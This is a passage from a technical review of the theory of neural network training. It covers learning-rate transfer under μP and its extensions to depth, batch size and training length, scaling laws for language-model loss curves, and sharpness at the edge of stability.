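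A pass through Wikitext-103 is very short compared with language model pretraining, and the width needed for agreement grew with training time. These experiments support the mean-field limit as a description of early training. They are much weaker evidence that a modern model is still close to its limit at the end of a run over trillions of tokens.

### Why the best learning rate settles first

Yang and colleagues pointed out that if the small model had reached the limit, it would be as good as the large one, and nobody would need to train the large one. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a width where the loss is still improving. The existence of a limit doesn't explain this, because it doesn't imply that the best learning rate converges before the loss does.

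Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss surface at the current weights, limits how large a step can be before training becomes unstable. Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that under μP sharpness rose to a level that hardly depended on width and stayed there, while the loss and the neural tangent kernel differed increasingly between widths as training went on. This is consistent with the best learning rate staying stable across widths, but Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, object that the link between sharpness and the best rate remains unclear.

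Ghosh and colleagues worked out how quickly the best learning rate must converge as width grows. Suppose the gap between the loss at width n and the loss at infinite width shrinks as n^(−α), and the error in the best learning rate shrinks as n^(−β). Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so an error in the rate raises the loss by about the square of that error, or n^(−2β). Tuning on a small model is more efficient than tuning the large one directly only if this increase shrinks faster than the loss gap, that is, if β > α/2.

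For example, let α = 0.5, so that making a network four times as wide halves its loss gap. If β is also 0.5, the extra loss from using the small model's learning rate falls to a quarter, and transfer is useful. If β is 0.25, the extra loss only halves, and transfer has no advantage in the long run.

μP doesn't guarantee the faster rate. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer μP networks on an artificial task whose target depends on a few directions in the input. The best learning rate stayed put over a range of widths and then jumped at width 8,192, so that tuning on narrower networks would have given a poor setting for wider ones.

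Their explanation for the success with language models is a conjecture. At each step they split the fall in the loss into a part that comes from a few dominant directions in each weight matrix and a remainder. In transformers of various widths, the dominant part was nearly the same at every width and accounted for most of the improvement. The remainder grew with width, especially late in training. If the dominant part determines the best learning rate, a small model is enough to find that rate. The remainder was associated with harder examples, where the extra width helps.

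A proof exists only for a much simpler case. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, considers a deep linear network trained by gradient descent on squared error, with the first and last layers frozen. After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η, because each of the L trained layers contributes a factor that contains η. Under μP, the terms above the first power vanish as the width grows, and the loss becomes a parabola in η. With a single training example and inputs of typical size 1, its minimum is at η = 1/L. The best rate at width n differs from its limit by about 1/√n. Hayou also proves that the best rate converges for any fixed number of steps, and shows that under standard scaling the best rate after one step goes to zero as the width grows.

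The difference in speed that makes transfer useful also limits what we can learn from it. μP can get a model's settings exactly right without predicting what the model will learn. A 40-million-weight model and a 6.7-billion-weight model can share a learning rate even though the larger one predicts text far better, so the learning rate must be insensitive to most of what separates them. The 1/n rule doesn't depend on the data, so it would be the same for a model trained on court judgments as for one trained on abusive forum posts.

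### Extending the rules to depth

Most large models are deeper as well as wider than the small models used for tuning, and the original μP has no rule for depth. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 1/√depth and 1/depth scalings in language models of 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and initial spread stayed the same across depths only with 1/depth. The paper calls the 1/depth version CompleteP, because it is the only one of the scalings in which every layer keeps learning features as depth grows.

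They then trained models of 75 million to 1.9 billion weights, with 20 tokens of text per weight. At the largest size, CompleteP needed 11.8 percent less computation than μP to reach the same loss when each used its best shape. For a model with 179 layers, the reduction was 34.4 percent. CompleteP also made deep, narrow models more competitive. Engineers commonly make the width about 100 times the number of layers, following an early study that used standard scaling. With CompleteP, a ratio of about 10 was still close to the best, so deep models may have done worse in the earlier study because they were trained with the wrong settings.

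Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, disagree with the CompleteP paper about the 1/√depth scaling. In their experiments, learning rates transferred across depth with both scalings, and 1/√depth gave a slightly lower loss for the largest model. Successful transfer alone evidently can't determine which infinite-depth limit describes a real transformer. The researchers also note that CompleteP's published code did not follow its own rule for ε, a small constant in Adam that prevents division by zero. They don't establish that this caused the difference in results, but such an implementation detail could easily affect a test of the theory.

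### Batch size and training length

μP assumes that the amount of data stays fixed, but large models also train for longer and on larger batches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use a different limit for these, in which the training steps become very small.

The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. When noise dominates, Adam's steps are mostly random moves whose size is the learning rate η, and after k steps they have moved a weight by about η√k. If the batch is four times as large, the same data provides only a quarter as many steps, so η has to double to keep η√k the same. The larger batch also halves the noise, and Adam divides by the size of the noise, so with η doubled each step moves four times as far along the true gradient. This makes up for taking a quarter as many steps. The learning rate should therefore grow as the square root of the batch size. The same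 argument gives a square-root rule for weight decay. In tests, learning rates transferred with this rule and failed to transfer without it.

They found that, at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training steps. If the model of width 4,096 in the earlier example also trains on 16 times as many tokens as the small model, its hidden-layer rate falls again, from 0.00025 to about 0.00006. If the extra tokens go into larger batches instead, the effects of more tokens and larger batches cancel, and the rate stays at 0.00025.

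The rule for training length has weaker support than the one for batch size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw the pattern in their data and proposed an explanation. Bjorck and colleagues had earlier fitted exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size, while the square-root rule has an exponent of 0.5. The experiments also used only one dataset and one schedule for lowering the learning rate, and a different schedule might change the exponent.

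Rules for all four dimensions make it practical to tune much more than a single learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues searched for separate settings for 13 types of component in a 50-million-weight model. Without separate settings, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. They transferred the settings, with no further tuning, to a model of about a billion weights, where training was still about 1.3 times as fast. They don't know whether the benefit shrank because it disappears at larger scales or because the transfer was imperfect.

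### Which of the rules matter

Yang and colleagues argued that μP is the only parameterization that allows transfer across width. Everett, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), using tens of thousands of language models with up to 26.8 billion weights. They scaled the learning rate separately for each type of layer in four parameterizations, including the standard one and the lazy one used for the neural tangent kernel. With Adam, good settings transferred in all four, though less precisely in one.

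A model with 15.3 billion weights in the standard parameterization even beat a μP model with 26.8 billion. The standard model used a constant learning rate for the embedding, learning rates proportional to 1/n for the other layers, and multipliers tuned on a small model. Everett and colleagues point out that the comparison in *Tensor Programs V* had favoured μP, because only the μP models had separate learning rates and tuned multipliers.

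But these best learning rates scale exactly as in the μP column of the table. Everett and colleagues dropped only the smaller initial size of the output weights, which depends on the assumption that changes in the stream line up fully with those weights. So their result confirms the derivation's learning rates but casts doubt on its initial size for the output weights. They also measured how well weights line up with activations during training, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means fully. The hidden layers never exceeded 0.8, and the values changed a great deal during a run.

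Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, narrowed the cause down further. They started from a standard transformer in which every learning rate shrinks as 1/n. μP differs from it in four ways: the embedding's learning rate, the initial size of the output weights, the scaling of attention scores, and the learning rate of the normalization layers, which rescale the stream. The researchers trained models with all 16 combinations of these choices. Switching only the embedding's learning rate to μP's rule made hyperparameters transfer about as well as in μP, and undoing that change in μP brought the instabilities back. The initial size of the output weights probably matters little because engineers start training with a warmup, gradually raising the learning rate from near zero, which already removes the excess sharpness.

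Like the DMFT equations, μP assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows, but real runs have many more steps than neurons and use more data for larger models. Kalra and Barkeshli think μP's success under these conditions still needs explaining.

### Weight decay and the effective learning rate

Kosson and colleagues argue that for most of a training run, weight decay does the work that people credit to μP. They measure each update as a fraction of the existing weights, since the same change matters more to small weights than to large ones. For a layer with weights W and output Y,

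|ΔY| / |Y| = R · |ΔW| / |W|

where R says how much better the update lines up with the layer's inputs than the weights do. At initialization the weights are random and R is about √n. μP cancels this by making the relative change in the weights shrink as 1/√n.

In language models with the Llama architecture, R fell to about 1 at every width soon after training began. One reason is batch size. In the derivation, an update lines up with the example that produced it, but a real batch also contains about a million other tokens. If their gradients were independent, their combined random effect on a given token would exceed the effect of the token's own gradient by a factor of √(batch size/width), which is 16 for a batch of 1,048,576 tokens and a width of 4,096. The other reason is that the weights soon consist mostly of past updates, so they line up with the inputs about as well as a new update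 does.

With R near 1, the relative change in the weights should be the same at every width, so μP's reduction is wrong. Weight decay can undo this reduction. At each step, AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay setting. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth from new updates. The relative change in the weights then depends only on the product ηλ, and scales as √(ηλ).

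Suppose the small model uses η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. At 16 times the width, μP lowers η to 0.00025. If λ stays at 0.1, the relative updates end up four times smaller than in the small model. Raising λ to 1.6 keeps both the product ηλ and the relative updates unchanged. In models of up to a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, learning rates transferred well when λ was raised this way and poorly when it was held fixed.

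In this account, μP's lower learning rate helps only at the start of training, before the weights reach their balance, so it acts as an extra warmup. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing μP's scaling with other warmups. A long linear warmup didn't help enough, but one that rose exponentially nearly matched μP, although it was slightly less stable at high learning rates.

Everett and colleagues got good transfer with no weight decay, which could be an objection to this account. Kosson and colleagues answer that without decay, the weights keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate, so the relative updates again become similar at all widths. They advise engineers to keep μP but scale λ along with it, as Kalra and Barkeshli and the Apple group already do. They mainly dispute the explanation for why μP works. The mean-field argument correctly describes the first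 part of a run, but a balance between updates and decay, which the derivation of μP leaves out, seems to account for the rest.

More recent work treats this balance as the quantity to transfer. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues that engineers should transfer an effective learning rate, which depends on both the learning rate and weight decay. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the learning rate divided by the size of the weights, and reports that these two quantities affect the pretraining loss mainly through their ratio. This law is phenomenological; an exact version would hold if rescaling the weights left the model's output unchanged, but that isn't quite true of transformers. The law would simplify transfer, since a theory would only have to predict how the ratio should change over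 a run for a given model size, batch size and amount of data. Engineers could then use any combination of learning rate and weight decay that produces that schedule.

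## Laws for the loss curve of language models

μP can supply the right learning rate for a large model, but it gives no estimate of the loss that the model will reach. For that, engineers extrapolate from small runs using scaling laws, the most successful phenomenological theory of neural network training.

### Size, data and compute

The standard formula has one term for data and one for model size:

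L(N, D) = L₀ + A·D^(−p) + B·N^(−q)

N is now the number of weights in the whole model, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers come from the fit. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, because most texts can continue in more than one way. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. If each is 0.2 and both exponents are 0.3, ten times as much text would halve the data term and lower the reducible loss from 0.4 to 0.3, but no amount of text could lower it below 0.2 without a larger model.

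Joel Hestness and colleagues reported power laws of this kind in 2017. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of transformer language models follows a power law in model size, in data and in compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the two-term formula and concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained a model called Chinchilla with a better balance between size and data, and many papers now call the formula the Chinchilla law.

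The balance follows from a short calculation. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Minimizing the loss under this constraint gives

p·A·D^(−p) = q·B·N^(−q)

The two terms therefore keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows, so the reducible loss of well-balanced models is a single power of compute. Reflection AI used this form to forecast Beam's loss. If p and q are equal, model size and the amount of data should both grow as the square root of the budget.

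### A power law from a solvable model

The formula fits well but doesn't explain the power laws in it. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) derives them for networks in the lazy regime, where the error splits into independent modes that each shrink at their own rate. With the modes numbered from fastest to slowest, the paper assumes that mode k shrinks at a rate proportional to k^(−b) and carries a share of the target's variance proportional to k^(−a), a pattern that roughly matches measurements on real datasets.

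Mode k then takes a time of about k^b to learn, so by time t the network has learned about the first t^(1/b) modes. The loss is the variance left in all the others. Adding up k^(−a) over every mode beyond some number k* gives roughly k*^(−(a−1)), and with k* = t^(1/b) this becomes

L(t) ∝ t^(−(a−1)/b)

If a = b = 1.5, the exponent is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The network has learned about 100 modes at time 1,000 and about 400 at time 8,000. The remaining loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of modes learned, so training eight times as long halves the loss. Each mode shrinks exponentially, but the sum of many modes with very different rates follows a power law.

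The loss depends on model size in a similar way. A network with N parameters can capture only about N modes, so except on very easy tasks, its loss eventually levels off at a value proportional to N^(−(a−1)). In the example, quadrupling N halves this floor. The exponents for size and time differ because each additional parameter lets the network capture about one more mode, but each mode takes longer to learn than the one before it.

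If compute is N times t, the most efficient way to halve the loss therefore takes 32 times the compute, with eight times the training time and four times the model size. Training time should grow faster than model size whenever b is greater than 1, and Bordelon and colleagues note that this is consistent with a small asymmetry in Hoffmann's results. The model also accounts for Vyas and colleagues' finding that, in real networks, the average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. Averaging removes the random differences between narrow networks, but it can't recover the modes that all of them miss.

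To test the theory, Bordelon and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify small images as living or non-living things. They measured a and b from its kernel at initialization and predicted that the loss would fall as compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. A version restricted to lazy training followed this prediction closely. Networks that could change their features improved much faster, so a theory of the lazy regime isn't enough to explain the exponents that engineers measure.

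### How feature learning changes the exponent

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the solvable model so that its features change during training. The lazy exponent is s = (a−1)/b. If s is less than 1, the network would need infinitely large coefficients on its initial features to match the target exactly, so its weights keep growing. The tangent kernel grows with them, which speeds up learning.

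The new exponent, χ, comes from a self-consistency condition. Suppose the loss falls as t^(−χ). Bordelon and colleagues show that the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), which means that by time t the network has made as much progress as a lazy one would make by time t^(2−χ). Its loss is therefore proportional to t^(−s(2−χ)). The two expressions for the loss agree only if χ = s(2−χ), or

χ = 2s/(1+s)

With s = 1/3, χ is 1/2, so halving the loss takes four times as much training, compared with eight times for the lazy network. The exponent for model size stays the same, so with the best mix of size and training, halving the loss takes 16 times the compute instead of 32. Feature learning improves χ by at most a factor of two. For easier tasks, with s above 1, it lowers the loss without changing χ.

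The formula was accurate for multilayer networks learning artificial functions on a circle, and for networks learning handwritten digits. On a large set of small colour photographs, the loss followed the predicted exponent at first and then fell faster. Bordelon and colleagues suspect that real networks learn new features, whereas the model only lets them reweight their initial ones. The model also assumes squared error and plain stochastic gradient descent, while language models use cross-entropy and Adam. The theory makes it plausible that feature learning steepens the loss curves of language models too, but the experiments don't test this.

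### Laws that include the learning rate schedule

The Chinchilla law gives the loss only at the end of a run, because engineers lower the learning rate during training and this reduces the loss. A run stopped halfway still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to end at that point.

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the loss at every step:

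L = L₀ + A·S₁^(−p) − c·S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at every step so far. It replaces the amount of data, on the reasoning that a step at a low learning rate moves the weights less. S₂ measures how far the learning rate has fallen. Each cut adds to S₂ gradually, because the loss responds to a cut with a delay. With the setting Tissue and colleagues used, each cut's contribution approaches 1,000 times the size of the cut over a few thousand steps.

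They trained a model of 594 million weights for 20,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with one that fell along a cosine curve. The fit gave

L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

For a run of 60,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0002, S₁ is 12, S₂ is zero, and the formula predicts a loss of 2.74. If the learning rate instead stays constant for 48,000 steps and then falls steadily to zero, S₁ drops to 10.8 and S₂ rises to about 0.18. The lower S₁ raises the predicted loss slightly, but the higher S₂ more than offsets this, and the prediction falls to 2.67. Tissue and colleagues compared such predictions with 60,000-step runs on several schedules that they had not used in the fit. The mean error was about 0.2 percent, even though some of these schedules raised the learning rate again partway through, which neither of the fitted runs did.

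Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, looked more closely at the response to a single cut. They trained a model for 8,000 steps, abruptly lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009, and measured how much better it did than a run whose learning rates had the same sum but had stayed constant. The gain rose towards 0.09, quickly at first and then very slowly. Tissue's formula implies an exponential approach to the final gain, but a power law fitted better:

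gain = B·(size of the cut)·[1 − (1 + c·x)^(−g)]

Here x is the sum of the learning rates since the cut, multiplied by a power of the new learning rate, and B, c and g are constants. The full law adds up the gains from all the cuts in a schedule.

Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to three runs at each of three model sizes and tested them on other schedules, some of which were three times as long. The table gives the relative errors.

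| Model size | Tissue and colleagues, mean error | Tissue and colleagues, worst error | Luo and colleagues, mean error | Luo and colleagues, worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.14% | 0.47% | 0.12% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.22% | 0.94% | 0.13% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.25% | 1.00% | 0.19% | 0.70% |

Both laws are very accurate, and the differences between them are small. Designing a schedule with a law is a harder test, because an optimizer will exploit any flaw in the formula. Luo and colleagues treated the learning rate at every step as an unknown and searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The schedule they found held the learning rate constant for most of the run and then lowered it almost to zero. In actual training, its final loss was more than 0.02 lower than that of the usual cosine schedule, although the law had not been fitted to any schedule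 of this shape. They also proved that the same search with Tissue's law leads to a degenerate schedule, so a formula can predict the loss of ordinary schedules well and still be a poor guide to the best one.

Luo and colleagues proved that a formula very similar to this law holds for noisy gradient descent on a quadratic loss, if the curvatures and the noise follow power laws. In the original law, the response to a learning-rate cut depends on the new learning rate. In the derived formula it doesn't, perhaps because a quadratic loss has fixed curvature, while a real network's sharpness changes with the learning rate.

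The constants must also come from runs of the same model with the same peak learning rate and batch size. The fit became somewhat worse at higher peak rates and deviated slightly over long runs. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the law to the effective learning rate of one group of weights, which some recent work on hyperparameter transfer also favours.

### One curve for models of different sizes

The loss curves of small and large models start at similar values but end at different ones and cover very different amounts of compute. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the curves become nearly identical after a simple rescaling. They subtracted the irreducible loss from each curve, divided the result by its value at the end of the run, and measured progress as a fraction of the run's total compute.

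The Chinchilla law explains why this works. Suppose the loss during a run with a constant learning rate follows the two-term formula, and each model trains for the length that is optimal for its size. At the end of every run the data term is then q/p times the size term. Writing r for this ratio and x for the fraction of the run completed, the rescaled loss is

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−p) + 1)/(r + 1)

which doesn't contain the model size. With p = q = 0.5, for example, every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss when it is a quarter of the way through. If some models train for too long or too short a time, the ratio differs between them and the curves no longer coincide.

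Qiu and colleagues trained transformers of about 10 million to 80 million weights to predict the next token in encoded images and in records of chess games. They judged the match between rescaled loss curves against random variation and did not report a percentage error for held-out runs. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves differed about as much as the reducible losses of a single model trained from different random starts. When the learning rate fell to zero, they differed by less than that for up to the last half of training. Dividing each curve by its own final loss makes this possible by cancelling much of the random variation, since a run with a slightly high loss near the end tends to finish slightly high.

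Qiu and colleagues used a simple model of gradient noise to explain why the curves still coincide when the schedule changes their shape. Noise keeps the weights fluctuating, which adds an excess loss proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient. They measured this variance during training and fitted a single constant, 0.21. Using runs with a constant learning rate as the baseline, the model then predicted the loss curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. The variance was nearly proportional to the reducible loss, with a factor that depended only on the fraction of the run completed. A given schedule therefore changes the curves for all model sizes by the same factor.

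The collapse also helps find mistakes. In a separate experiment with ordinary layered networks, Qiu and colleagues replaced μP with the same learning rate at every width. Among the smaller networks, the final losses hardly changed, but the rescaled curves visibly separated.

The DMFT equations come from a limit in which the length of training stays fixed. These results suggest a different limit, in which model size and training time grow together and the loss curves agree throughout the run. No one has derived this limit, and Qiu and colleagues assume the power laws. Their models were tiny and were not trained on ordinary text, so the evidence for large language models is indirect.

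### Why the curve slows down

All these laws work best after the earliest part of training. Qiu and colleagues left the first billion tokens out of their fit, and the schedule laws model the warmup only roughly. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied the transition out of this early part. They trained models of 14 million to 472 million weights and also examined the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve consists of two nearly straight lines, a steep one followed by a much flatter one. The lines meet after roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps, at a bend that Mircea and colleagues call loss deceleration.

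After the bend, the loss at step T is approximately

L_T = L_d · (t_d/T)^r

where t_d and L_d are the step and the loss at the bend, and r is the slope of the flatter line. This estimate was typically within 1 percent of the final loss. It describes runs that have already happened, so the error isn't comparable with that of a forecast.

The loss curves of larger models bend at a lower loss, with one tiny exception, and usually fall faster after the bend. The 14-million-weight model's curve bent at a loss of 4.05 and then had a slope of 0.013, so doubling the number of steps lowered its loss by less than 1 percent. The 472-million-weight model's curve bent at 3.16 and then had a slope of 0.035, so doubling the steps lowered its loss by about 2.4 percent. OLMo-7B had a slope of 0.053.

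Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which an update that lowers the loss on some tokens raises it on others. If the loss falls by 0.10 on half the tokens and rises by 0.09 on the other half, the average size of the change is 0.095, but the overall loss falls by only 0.005 because about 95 percent of the change cancels out.

The measured cancellation rose from about 50 to 95 percent around the bend in the loss curve, which by itself slows progress by a factor of ten. The individual changes also became smaller, but only by a factor of 1.5. Over the same period, the gradients from different tokens came to oppose one another almost completely.

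This accounting is exact and locates the slowdown in conflicts between tokens, but it doesn't by itself explain why the conflicts arise. In the solvable model, by contrast, the modes never interfere, and progress slows only because the remaining ones are slow to learn. The two accounts may be compatible, since one divides the loss by mode and the other by token, but it is unclear how they fit together. Mircea and colleagues hope that reducing the conflicts directly could improve a model without making it larger. Doing so would also be a good test of whether the conflicts cause the slowdown.

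### Forecasting a run from its beginning

The schedule laws need complete runs of the same model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a run can be forecast from only its first 20 percent. It compared 11 language models with eight other methods on 682 real training runs. The language models also received the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code. The score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

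OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 at predicting the loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning. A score of 0.66 means the typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. LC-PFN, a network trained to extrapolate learning curves, scored 0.62 without any information about the experiment. The strongest language models achieved most of their score when given only the first tenth of a run. So the early shape of a loss curve already contains most of what anyone can currently predict about it, as one would expect if the curves follow simple laws.

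Reward curves from reinforcement learning were much less predictable. The best language model scored 0.43 on them, and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored only 0.13. All methods also lost most of their skill on 232 runs by individual users, many of which had only a few recorded points. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

Information from outside the curve helped in some cases. Showing the language models related runs reduced their error on loss curves by 39 percent. Zhao and colleagues also trained a set of models with code changes that took effect only after the first 20 percent of training. Given a description of each change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in this way. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the 20 percent mark was right 46 percent of the time. The language models evidently contain a good deal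 of information about how particular changes affect training, but not in the form of a law that someone could write down and check.

### Predicting the exponents from text

Every scaling law so far uses measured exponents. A full theory would derive them from the data and the architecture, and Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems. Part of the difficulty is that power laws are easy to explain. One theory derives them from the number of dimensions along which the data vary, and another from skills that become rarer in a regular way. In some experiments, power laws appeared even though the data had no obvious power-law structure. Predicting the shape of the curve is therefore only a weak test of a theory, and predicting the value of the exponent is a much better one.

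Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, attempt this for the data exponent p. They start from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Tokens that are close together are strongly correlated, and the correlation at a distance of n tokens falls roughly as n^(−β). A sample of D tokens gives an estimate of any correlation with random noise of about 1/√D. The correlation is visible only if it exceeds the noise, which holds up to a distance of about

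n* = D^(1/(2β))

The second ingredient is the value of context. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and with n tokens of context the remaining uncertainty exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). A model that makes good use of the last n* tokens therefore has a reducible loss proportional to n*^(−γ), which gives

p = γ/(2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted loss exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. Ten times as much text should therefore extend the useful context by a factor of 3.7 and lower the reducible loss by about 35 percent. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on different amounts of each text, and the measured exponents agreed with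 the predictions within the errors over most of the range.

Learning curves for predictions from different context lengths also fell approximately onto a single curve when rescaled using only γ and β. This makes it less likely that the agreement between exponents was a coincidence.

The prediction has no constant fitted to the scaling curve itself, but one of its inputs, γ, was estimated from trained models. Counting is enough to find β. For γ, there are far too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues used the losses of models trained on the largest available sample. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which supports their view that γ is a property of the text. Still, predicting the exponent for a new dataset would require first training a good model on it.

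The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within reach. Separate measurements on TinyStories supported this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and fixed kernels. The theory covers only the case where data are the bottleneck, so it doesn't give the exponents for model size or compute.

In the experiments, the useful context was a few tens of tokens at the largest dataset sizes. Current language models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at that scale. The correlations they measured in the Wikipedia text follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it, and the prediction uses only the first. If the theory is right, the scaling exponent could change once a dataset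 is large enough for models to use context beyond that distance, and a fit to smaller runs would not predict this change.

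## Laws for curvature and internal representations

Scaling laws don't describe what happens inside the network, but researchers have also found regularities in quantities measured there. The best understood of these quantities is sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Curvature here means the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move in that direction. Sharpness is computed as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

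### Why large steps become unstable

The connection between sharpness and the learning rate is easiest to see with a single weight x and the loss L = ½Sx², which has curvature S everywhere. The slope is Sx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηS) · x(t)

If S is below 2/η, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so x shrinks towards the minimum at zero. If S is above 2/η, the factor is less than −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

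With η = 0.1, the curvature limit 2/η is 20. For S = 15, a weight that starts at 1 moves to −0.5 and then 0.25. For S = 21, it moves to −1.1 and then 1.21, and after 50 steps it is more than 100 away from the minimum. A quadratic loss with many weights splits into independent directions that each behave like this, so training diverges if even one direction has curvature above 2/η.

### The edge of stability

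In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness usually reaches 2/η even when training succeeds, although the reasoning above suggests it should stay below that value. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from the entire training set at every step. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it nearly always rose, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it stayed at or just above that value for most of the remaining training. They named this regime the edge of stability.

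In one small image classifier with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as in the one-weight example, and after about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. But training did not diverge, and the loss soon fell again and kept falling over the long run, with many brief increases.

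To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, Cohen and colleagues lowered the rate partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped at the new limit.

Avoiding this regime would make training very slow. The sharpness of a standard image network rose from about 6 to 2,228 during training with extremely small steps. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, while the same network finished training in 329 steps with a learning rate of 0.16.

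The same behaviour appeared in many architectures, including a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Sharpness rose less in wider networks, and it doesn't rise in the lazy limit, because the curvature hardly changes during training. With small batches, sharpness doesn't settle at a value predictable from the learning rate, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness. This restriction is important for language models because they are trained on batches.

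The limit of 2/η comes from a calculation, but progressive sharpening is still mostly an empirical law. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have proved that it occurs in deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The linear case gives some idea of the cause. For a single mode with loss ½(s − ab)² and equal weights a and b, the sharpness starts near s, falls to s/2, and then rises to 2s. Each weight multiplies the effect of the other, so as both grow, a given change to either one alters the output more.

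### How training stabilizes itself

A quadratic approximation of the loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it can't explain why training doesn't diverge at the edge of stability. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains this with the next term in the expansion, the cubic term, which describes how the curvature changes with the parameters.

Suppose the weights are swinging around a central point w̄ and are currently a distance x away from it along the steepest direction, u. The gradient there is approximately

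∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second changes sign with x, which produces the swings. The third contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the centre. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Doubling the width of the swings makes this push four times as strong.

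The two-weight loss L = ½yx² shows the effect exactly. It is a valley whose curvature from side to side, in the x direction, is y. The slope in the y direction is ½x², so every step lowers y, whichever side of the valley the weights are on. With η = 0.1 again and a start at x = 1 and y = 21, just above the limit of 20, the swings in x grow to about 1.8. By the tenth step y has fallen below 20, and the swings start to shrink.

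In a real network, progressive sharpening then raises the sharpness again, and the cycle repeats. The instability of gradient descent moves it back to a region that is flat enough, so it doesn't have to find one by chance.

### The average path of the weights

Following every swing is difficult, particularly when several directions reach the limit together, because their swings interact and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, showed that for most purposes it is also unnecessary. They average the motion over a short time. The swings cancel, since the weights spend as much time on one side as on the other, but the push towards lower sharpness remains. The averaged weights follow

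dw/dt = −η [ ∇L(w) + ½σ²·∇S(w) ]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings.

The equation doesn't say how large σ² is, but only one value is consistent with the observation that sharpness stays at 2/η. The swings must be just large enough for their downward push to cancel progressive sharpening, which gives

σ² = 2 (−∇L · ∇S) / |∇S|²

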